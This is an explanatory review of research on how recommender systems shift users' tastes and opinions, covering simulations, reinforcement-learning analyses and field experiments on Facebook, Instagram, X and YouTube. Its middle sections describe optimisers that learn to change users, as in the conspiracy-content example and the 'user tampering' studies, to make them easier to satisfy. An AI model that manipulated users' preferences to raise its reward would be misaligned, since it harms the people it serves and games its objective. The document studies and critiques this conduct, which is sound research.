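Choosing recommendations at random, with the right probabilities, can keep preferences from drifting under biased assimilation. Suppose a listener's taste lies halfway between folk and jazz, which are fairly similar, and the service has nothing in between. If it always plays folk, she becomes a folk listener. If it chooses between the two by coin toss each time, their effects cancel on average and her taste stays close to where it began. Dean and Morgenstern give a general method for choosing such probabilities. It requires a sufficiently varied catalogue,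 a good estimate of the person's initial taste, and a person who responds less strongly over time, since her taste never settles if her responses stay equally strong.

### Why high ratings come easily

Dean and Morgenstern also show that maximising ratings is almost trivial under biased assimilation, because the service only has to find something the person likes a little and keep recommending it. With η = 1, an item that starts with an affinity of 0.9 gets an average rating of more than 0.999 over 1,000 showings, and one that starts at 0.2 gets 0.998. The ratings hardly differ, but the similarity between the person's final and original tastes is 0.9 in the first case and only 0.2 in the second.

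If the service always picks the available item closest to each person's taste, the people around each item come to share one taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It need not polarise the population, because tastes may converge around many different items. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues had already studied self-reinforcing loops of this general kind in 2019 and called them degenerate feedback loops.

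A simulation by Krauth shows how a bad recommender can become a good one by changing its users' tastes. He created 1,000 users and 1,700 items, with tastes for topics spread evenly around 3 on a five-point scale. One recommender, TopPop, offered everyone the items with the highest average ratings. When tastes were fixed, it did no better than random recommendations, because no topic was more popular than another. Krauth then let each recommendation raise the user's taste for its topic and lower her taste for the others, and he also modelled boredom. TopPop's ratings now rose substantially over time, and after 100,000 recommendations it had pushed the average taste for two of the topics above 4.5. The same response rule made a neural-network recommender do worse, so the rule alone does not determine how well a service performs.

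### More variety for each person, less for the population

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated how recommenders affect the variety of things people choose. They started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, with the purchases sorted into 1,561 product categories. For two simulated years, each customer buys as many things each day as she did in the real data. With a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, she picks from the recommender's top 20. Otherwise she chooses for herself. The recommender is retrained every month on the purchases so far. The researchers tried several recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 100%.

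They measured variety by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few products. Going from no adoption to full adoption spread individuals' purchases more evenly on average, lowering the average individual's Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Across the whole population, purchases generally became more concentrated, and collective diversity fell by as much as 28%. The main exception was NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, which left collective diversity about the same as it was without recommendations.

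These two results are compatible because people can each diversify towards the same product. Suppose four shoppers, each with a different favourite product, make ten purchases each. At first, each buys her favourite nine times and coffee once. Recommendations then lead each shopper to buy her favourite five times and coffee five times. Each shopper's purchases are now evenly split, so her Gini falls from 0.4 to 0. But coffee's share of all purchases rises from 10% to 50%, and the collective Gini rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

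The individual measure, however, covers only products that the person has already bought. Someone who buys two products ten times each scores 0, the lowest possible value, while someone who buys one product 11 times and nine others once each scores 0.45, even though she has tried five times as many products. A lower individual Gini therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has discovered new products.

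A follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), changes the interpretation of the individual result. The researchers ran eight recommenders on data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, again for two simulated years. At the end of the simulation, higher adoption rates generally went with more even individual consumption, mildly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But when the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed people over time, individual diversity fell in every case. Heavy users of recommendations had more varied consumption at the start, but it narrowed over time, as it did for everyone else.

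The researchers attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop, but their results make that doubtful. The narrowing followed a similar course whatever the adoption rate. If recommendations were the main cause, it should have been faster when simulated people followed them more often. Part of the narrowing may come from how simulated people choose for themselves, or from repeat purchases accumulating in their histories.

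Collective concentration changed much more on Amazon than on Last.fm. On Amazon, a recommender called SpectralCF raised the collective Gini from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of products under the same recommender, coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while sales of electrical outlets fell 86%. On Last.fm, the most popular tracks gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them, so some of the apparent gain in individual variety came from listeners dividing their time differently among familiar music.

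### Users who decline recommendations

In most of these models, users do nothing to protect their tastes, but Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model users who can. Their users follow the anchored rule, except that the opinions of friends replace the user's own current opinion. Content affects a user directly only if she clicks on it. A reactive user checks how far her opinion has moved from her original one. Whenever the distance reaches a set tolerance, she divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number.

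Suppose a service always recommends the same position to a user without friends, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 as before. If she always clicks, her opinion ends up 62.5% of the way from where it started to the recommended position. If she clicks 60% of the time, it ends up about 42% of the way there on average. A reactive user who starts with a 60% probability of clicking, and divides it by 1.2 at each reduction, has a probability of about 10% after ten reductions. If clicking would otherwise keep pushing her past her tolerance, her clicking probability eventually falls to zero and her opinion returns to where it started.

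A user's friends weaken this defence, because they keep clicking and still influence her opinions. In a simulation with 10,000 users, reactive clicking kept opinions close to where social influence alone would have taken them, but generally did not restore users' original opinions. Reactive users also miss the enjoyment of the content they skip. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a reactive user is better off than a passive one if she cares enough about preserving her opinion relative to enjoying content.

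The defence is strong partly because of the model's assumptions. The clicking probability can fall but never rise, so complete withdrawal is the natural end point. The user also has to know her original opinion and notice that she has left it, which is difficult when the change is gradual. Most importantly, she moves back only because of the anchor. Under the plain exposure rule, a user who stopped clicking would keep whatever tastes she had by then.

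### Which results depend on the rule

Researchers assumed these response rules and did not estimate them from the users of a real service. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their formulas fit real recommender data, and they note that the formulas treat seeing an item as the same as consuming it. The psychological experiments don't establish which rule to use either. Repeated showings made people like product shapes more and paintings less, and the experiments on declining enjoyment lasted from under a minute to a few days, while a taste in music can take years to form.

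The least secure prediction of these models is that tastes become extreme. Biased assimilation leads to this result, but exposure to varied content, an anchor or satiation can each prevent it. Curmei and colleagues suggest rejecting any model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, and they cite audits of real systems that did not find the strong polarisation implied by theoretical models. Biased assimilation could still be one influence among many, but its long-run limit would then be a poor forecast of people's tastes.

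A more robust conclusion is that past offers affect what people later want, and that current ratings can conceal this. It holds under exposure and biased assimilation, and to a lesser degree with an anchor. It fails if the only response is satiation, because a rest restores the original tastes. A survey that counted only totals could also miss such changes, as it would if Ann and Ben swapped tastes. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite work by Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) in which recommendations influence every individual's opinion while the distribution of opinions across the population can stay the same.

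The Amazon and Last.fm simulations cannot test for preference shift, because they contain nothing that represents liking separately from buying or listening. When a simulated customer chooses for herself, the simulation first draws up a list of 40% generally popular products, 40% products she has often bought and 20% products new to her. Her chance of choosing each product on the list then depends on its popularity and random noise, with no term for how much she likes it. Barlacchi and colleagues describe this as a null model, a deliberately simple baseline. Its simplicity makes more robust the finding that demand can concentrate on a few products without any change in what people like. A rise in coffee's market share is therefore weak evidence that a recommender has made people like coffee more.

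## Why maximising satisfaction over time can reward changing the user

Most of the simulated recommenders above followed simple rules, such as showing each person whatever she currently liked best, and they changed people's tastes by accident. A service can instead use software that searches for the sequence of recommendations with the highest total score over weeks or months. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, the highest-scoring sequence may give people the easier ones.

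Software of this kind usually relies on reinforcement learning. At each step, it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which it uses to adjust its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes how this works in a news feed. The state is mainly a record of the user's recent clicks, an action is showing one or more articles, and the reward is engagement. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the software counts when it chooses an action. Instead of a fixed horizon, a system can use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

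### When the judge can change

The standard theory assumes a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person might be in. A dynamic-reward decision process, as they define it, has a transition rule of the form

T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

so an action can change the world, the person who judges it, or both. The state θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the usual methods of learning what people want cannot separate them. A change in θ is therefore not always a preference shift.

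The process doesn't specify which θ should do the judging, so a designer has to add that. Since a click reflects the user as she is at that moment, recommenders that learn from clicks in effect maximise what the paper calls real-time reward:

total = R(step 0, judged by θ₀) + R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + …

The software can raise this total by changing the user's preferences, because the user will judge later outcomes by the changed preferences. The total otherwise looks like a reasonable way to add up someone's satisfaction, and it resembles the day-by-day count of contented diners in the canteen.

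### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob dislikes this content at first. Showing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for one step turns him back. The two versions of Bob rate the system's actions as follows.

| Who is judging | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy content |
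|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

If the system shows the content at every step, original Bob rates the first showing at −100 and influenced Bob rates each later one at 100. The total over H steps is 100H − 200, compared with 10H if it leaves him alone.

| Steps counted | Always leave him alone | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
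| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is always to show the content. If the system has no end date and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the same policy is best whenever γ is above 0.55. At that threshold, a reward two steps away has less than a third of the weight of an immediate one, so the system does not have to look far ahead.

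The figure of 800 is the sum of one rating from original Bob and nine from influenced Bob. Original Bob would rate all ten showings at −1,000 and influenced Bob would rate them at 1,000, so neither would value them at 800.

One could accept this result on the grounds that, if the numbers are right, one bad step leads to nine good ones and perhaps leaves Bob better off. This argument assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and that points from different times can simply be added. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Letting original Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer would not help, since influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and each would keep trying to exceed the other.

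In another example from the paper, both versions of the person want the system to leave him alone, which makes the result harder to accept. The original version gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced version gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Over ten steps, leaving him alone earns 50. Influencing him nine times and then leaving him alone earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The real-time total is higher for the course that both versions of him would advise against, because influence makes him rate both options higher.

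However, one cannot conclude from the ratings alone that influencing Bob is wrong. In the paper's second example, which has exactly the same ratings, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but then feels energetic and wants more. Many people who would object to Bob's treatment would approve of Diana's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right policy, even if there is one.

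### A theorem about two sets of preferences

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes her reward function develop differently from that baseline.

This definition of an incentive includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happens to change the user. The change itself earns no reward, so under some earlier definitions the system would have no incentive to cause it. Carroll and colleagues do count this as an incentive, because optimising the objective successfully will still change the user.

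They prove that real-time reward creates an influence incentive under the following conditions.

- The process has finitely many states and actions, and chance plays no part in how it develops.
- The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
- The system can switch her to the second by taking a particular action in a state that it can reach, and in no other way.
- The switch is permanent.
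- After the switch, some policy earns a higher average reward per step in the long run than any policy could earn without it.

If all of these hold, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough, because switching brings a one-off loss and a recurring gain. If it loses 1,000 points and then raises the average by half a point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 2,000 steps. Over a long enough horizon, the gain outweighs the original person's objection to being changed, however strong it is.

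Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies. The conditions on chance and permanence would rarely hold exactly for real people. The last condition is also a real assumption, since new preferences are not always easier to satisfy than old ones. The theorem gives no limit on how long the horizon must be, and it concerns optimal policies, which training may fail to find.

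### What a longer horizon does

Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

First, longer episodes make more kinds of influence possible. Some changes take many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or gradually drawing her into a new habit. If a change takes 50 steps, software trained on 20-step episodes can't carry it out during training.

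Second, a longer horizon gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial loss. The system can convert Bob in a single step, but doing so is worthwhile only when the horizon is at least three steps.

Third, delayed harms start to count, which works in the opposite direction. Clickbait shows why a short horizon isn't safe either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates a sober article 10 and a clickbait headline 13. Clickbait makes her wary, and she then rates a sober article 4 and clickbait 0. A sober article restores her trust. A system with a one-step horizon shows clickbait whenever she trusts it and a sober article whenever she doesn't, so it averages 8.5. A system with a two-step horizon that replans before each choice always shows sober articles and averages 10.

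The short-horizon system has influenced the reader without planning to and left her less satisfied. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But lengthening the horizon enough to discourage clickbait may also let the system learn how to make people addicted.

Even for a single kind of influence, the effect of lengthening the horizon can reverse. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, as if a craze were wearing off.

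| Steps counted | Leave her alone | Influence her | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Leave alone |

In one case, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived case, it is optimal exactly when the number of steps is odd. Real systems are unlikely to behave like that, but a designer who does not already know how users respond has no general way to choose a safe horizon.

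### How software could learn to do this

Kasirzadeh and Evans explain how a recommender could learn to change users' preferences without having any direct record of them. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Her hidden interests therefore affect the clicks it records next, and the articles it shows her may affect those interests.

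This gives a causal chain from recommendations to interests to later clicks to reward. The software only has to learn that certain early recommendations tend to come before a run of successful later ones, without representing the steps in between. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the result user tampering and argue that no practical redesign of the state would easily remove the link.

They also simulated a recommender of political content that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, and then more reliably succeeded with content that matched their new views. This shows that an ordinary algorithm can find the strategy when it exists, but not that it exists on real platforms, because the researchers built the users' tendency to polarise into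 the simulation. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so what they call manipulation could include persuading somebody of a fact.

### Putting a price on the shift

If a score doesn't penalise changing people, one remedy is to add a penalty. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

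Each user's preferences were a position on a circle, and all users started near 130°. The recommender offered a selection of items, and users were more likely to choose those that suited them. Users then shifted towards tastes they expected future selections to satisfy, while still giving some weight to what they currently liked. This is a simple form of adaptive preference, in which what people want adjusts to what is available. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80° and 270°. Predictable users are easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those positions.

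A company cannot look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also tried to estimate them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten steps long, that contained only what users saw and what they chose. The network estimated each user's next preferences, and an assumed formula turned those into a predicted choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it make an offer, drew a choice from the model, added both to the history and repeated. The network's estimates were almost as good as those from a method given the exact rule for how users changed. They remained fairly accurate when the assumed formula was somewhat wrong.

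The researchers then scored the items that users chose by three sets of preferences: those the recommender had induced, those the users started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. They used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. The unpenalised systems maximised only the first score, while the penalised ones maximised the equally weighted sum of all three. In the results below, the researchers trained and judged each system with full knowledge of the simulated users.

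| Recommender | Induced preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system scored highest on current satisfaction, at 7.49, but the same items scored slightly below zero by the users' initial preferences. The system had gathered users into one small region of the circle. The unpenalised short-horizon system pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

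With the penalty, the long-horizon system's score by initial preferences rises to 6.21, but its score by induced preferences falls by about 30% to 5.28, below even that of the unpenalised short-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss of engagement as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The improvement in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised systems were maximising that sum. It is more informative that a single change to the objective stopped the same kind of algorithm from herding people.

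When the researchers used the estimated preferences for both training and evaluation, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised long-horizon system, which was the correct ranking. However, the estimates put the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, when its true value was 3.36. For the penalised system they gave 15.15, close to the true 15.52. A company that relied on the estimates would therefore have underestimated the damage done by the unpenalised system.

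Using initial preferences as the baseline penalises every change, including those people would welcome, and Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that tries to keep users' preferences static. Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either, because in this simulation they made users drift towards the side of the circle opposite the one the unpenalised systems favoured.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that this may not happen in real settings. The study therefore shows that a penalty can work when the problem exists, but not how common the problem is.

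### Leaving preferences out of the calculation

Another remedy is to stop rewarding the system for changes in the user's preferences. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which count an action's effects along some causal paths but not others. For a recommender, the excluded path runs through those preferences. Carroll and colleagues group the proposal with objectives that judge each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system.

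This works for Bob. Without the system he would have stayed as he was, so every showing of conspiracy content counts as −100 and the system doesn't show it to him. It also avoids a drawback of penalising change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them the same. A system with no incentive to change people loses no reward when a reader changes her mind after a good argument.

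But the same remedy fails with clickbait. The reader's loss of trust is also a change in how she judges, so the objective doesn't count it. In the invented example, the system scores every clickbait headline at 13, as a trusting reader would, and shows only clickbait. The real reader gives the first headline 13 and every later one 0. The remedy removes the system's incentive to exploit changes in its users, but also its incentive to avoid harmful changes.

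The method also relies on its side effects being fairly harmless, because ignoring a path does not stop the system from affecting people along it. Carroll and colleagues note that this assumption did not seem to hold in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender.

### Do real recommenders look far enough ahead?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it matters much in practice, because recommenders have traditionally aimed at the next click or purchase. A system that optimises only for the next step gets no reward for shaping a user's future tastes, and even a long-horizon system might never find a strategy that takes months to produce benefits.

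Krueger and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a short horizon is enough to keep a system from changing its users. They say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed when the training method would lead a capable enough learner to adopt that behaviour. A short horizon can hide an incentive without removing it, and a change in the training method can reveal it again.

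Researchers tested this with a simple game in which a program either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the horizon to one step, so the programs should have learned to defect. With basic training, they almost always did.

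The researchers then added selection by training many programs in parallel and regularly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, cooperation often became common. Programs that happened to cooperate had usually done so at the previous step too, so they scored higher and the procedure copied them. This selection had the same effect as counting future rewards, though no individual program did so.

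Q-learning with a one-step horizon also went wrong without selection, settling on cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The likely cause is that a program's current action resembles its previous one. Cooperation then tends to coincide with the rewards of earlier cooperation, so the algorithm overestimates its immediate benefit.

In a toy news recommender, training with selection made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift sooner and further. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from changes in who used the service. Users were more likely to return if they liked the top article, and within a few hundred steps a single type of user typically dominated. This changes the average preference without changing any individual user's preferences. At equal accuracy, systems trained with selection caused more change than those trained without it when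 accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a countermeasure called context swapping. It moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the later benefit of its actions goes to another program. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the original level in most settings, but it did not work well in the news recommender.

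A company might select in a similar way without meaning to. Its engineers could train several recommenders to predict the next click, try each on some users for three months, and keep the one with the best retention. If one version happened to make its users easier to retain, the engineers would choose it. The strength of this effect would depend on how much the versions differ in their influence on people, which the toy experiments can't show.

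Short-horizon training can also use a long-term measure as its target. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by its expected effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues report hearing from practitioners that repeatedly deploying a system and retraining it on such a measure should eventually lead to the same policy as full long-horizon optimisation.

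Bob's ratings show how this could happen. Suppose a service predicts the total rating over the ten steps after each possible recommendation and picks the option with the higher total. At first it leaves nearly everyone alone, apart from a few experiments. In the data from this period, showing original Bob conspiracy content leads to a total of −120, because the service then leaves influenced Bob alone, which he hates. Leaving original Bob alone leads to 100, so the service keeps doing that. But if Bob is already influenced, showing him more leads to 80 and leaving him alone leads to −10, so after retraining the service keeps showing the content to people who are already influenced. In the next round of data, showing original Bob the content therefore leads to 800, and after a second retraining the service starts showing it to people who haven't yet been influenced.

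The service never planned a sequence of recommendations, but it needed some converts in its data and accurate predictions about them. A real service might have neither.

Limited evidence suggests that platforms are optimising over longer horizons. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with YouTube and Meta among the leaders, and reported significant gains in real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans also name Facebook among the platforms that had begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues cited work on using it to improve user retention at a very large short-video service, but still considered it an open question whether such systems discover harmful long-term strategies. To answer that question, a company would have to measure what happens to its users. Checking the training horizon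 would not be enough, because programs with a one-step horizon learned to invest in the future in Krueger and colleagues' game.

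## What has been measured in people who use feeds and chatbots

Models can show that a service would gain by changing its users, but finding out whether a service has done so requires studying people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders influence preferences in undesirable or manipulative ways in practice. Researchers have since published several large experiments on feeds, mostly about political attitudes and rarely about tastes.

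A convincing test of preference shift needs a comparison group and a measure of preference other than use of the same system. It also needs a follow-up after people stop using the system, so that passing boredom or a bad mood isn't mistaken for a changed preference.

In most feed experiments, the randomly chosen comparison group gets a different feed rather than no feed, so the result is the difference between the effects of the two feeds. If both feeds changed people equally, the experiment would show no difference.

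### Displayed ratings and phone habits

Many services show a predicted rating beside a film or a song. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people predicted ratings for television shows and jokes, having secretly raised or lowered some of the predictions, and then asked people for their own ratings. People's ratings moved up or down with the altered predictions, and larger alterations moved them further. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so they were not just repeating the last number they had seen.

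The participants gave their ratings during the session, on much the same scale as the predictions. Someone who gives a joke four stars after seeing a prediction of four and a half may have enjoyed it more or may only have used the scale differently. Either effect corrupts the data for a recommender that learns from ratings, because a prediction that was too high will look partly correct.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some of them to spend less time on social media and a few similar apps for three weeks. During those weeks, the paid group used the apps for about 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group. The difference was still about 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and about 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. Using the apps now seems to make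 people want to use them more later, which economists call habit formation.

The researchers gave other participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, without paying them to use it. This cut use by about 22 minutes a day. People whose screen time already matched what they wanted would have had no reason to restrict themselves, so some of the original use came from a lack of self-control. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that this lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use.

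Habit and weak self-control both increase use, but they differ in what they mean for a service that treats use as a sign of preference. A person who has formed a habit may really want more than she did before, whereas a person with weak self-control uses more than she wants to, so her data overstate her preference from the start. The experiment separates these two causes well, but its main outcome is time on the apps. It also tested the apps as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the habit comes from their algorithms.

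### Three months of altered feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Academics and Meta researchers ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, around the 2020 American presidential election. One experiment reduced what people saw from "like-minded" sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that Facebook's software placed on the user's side of politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that these sources supplied about half of what the median American user saw, and sources on the other side about 15%.

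The study had 23,377 participants. For three months, the researchers moved like-minded content down the feeds of the treated group, which cut its share from more than half to 36%. In the comparison group, the share stayed at about 54%. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarization (hostility towards the other party and its supporters). The estimates were precise enough to rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread).

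This was a milder change than it may appear, because the posts that filled the gap came mostly from sources on neither side, and only about 7% of what the median user sees on Facebook is about politics. The treated users also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. Perhaps they missed seeing more of them, or perhaps the posts that remained after the demotion were the most interesting ones. Either way, there is no sign that seeing fewer of these posts for three months reduced users' interest in them. The researchers ran their surveys while the feed was still altered, so they have no follow-up, although having found no effect, they had little to follow up.

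Another experiment from the same project, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. The experiment covered roughly 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Reducing the number of reshared posts had no effect on attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with one of the researchers.

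All three experiments took something away from people who had already used the algorithm, often for years. If the algorithm had changed them early on, those changes might have lasted after it stopped.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that was possible because X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer, so some users switched to the algorithmic feed and others switched away from it. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table compares each group that switched with similar users who kept their original feed, and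 gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
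| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant in every row except the last, while none of the changes from switching it off are significant. For example, 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, compared with 41% of those who switched to the algorithm. The changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed.

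Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain part of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and it somewhat favoured conservative posts. People who had it switched on became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% against 8.0%), and posts from followed accounts still appear in a chronological feed. The researchers checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end, and the feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts. This result comes from a small subsample, but it shows how an algorithm can continue to affect what people see after it is switched off.

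Gauthier and colleagues describe the effects as persistent, but they did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people and survey them again to see whether the changed views lasted. Their evidence for persistence comes from a different group, long-standing users of the algorithm whose views did not change when they lost it. Those people might have been less responsive all along. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways they couldn't observe, such as a desire for control.

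The question about policy priorities comes closest to measuring a preference in the strict sense, because participants ranked policy areas. But a person may rank immigration higher because she has read more alarming news about it, while still wanting the same kind of country.

### Demoting hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how hostile the posts in people's feeds were, whereas Meta's researchers had changed which side the posts came from. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. A language model then checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them.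 The flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment ran in summer 2024, before an election, and 1,256 people completed it. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension spent a week either moving flagged posts far down the feed or adding some to it. The day after that week, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Nearly three quarters of participants had noticed no effect from the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

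The researchers equate each change with about three years of the national trend in partisan hostility. This comparison overstates the result, because the national trend has lasted, while the researchers measured feelings only a day later. The 95% confidence interval for the warming is also wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

When asked inside the feed during the treatment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about five points more. The differences in emotion were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. Had the researchers measured emotions only while people were scrolling, they might have mistaken a passing mood for a more lasting change.

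The reranking had no statistically significant effect on engagement, including time spent on X, reposts and likes. Platforms might therefore be able to demote this material without losing much engagement, though a study of this size could miss a small loss that a large company would care about.

### Twenty-three minutes of slanted video

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the common fear that YouTube's recommendations draw people into ever more extreme videos. They ran four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on an imitation of the site that used real videos and a modified version of YouTube's recommendations. In three of the experiments, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the balanced version offered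 two videos from each side, while the slanted version offered three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the other.

Conservatives with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced ones, and liberals with slanted recommendations chose them 6 points more often than liberals with balanced ones. But Liu and colleagues calculate that people who picked at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the videos on offer had changed. A service that treated these clicks as evidence of what people want would partly be measuring what it had recommended.

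Attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most differences between the slanted and balanced groups were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were differences of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of increasingly extreme videos, which also had no detectable polarizing effect.

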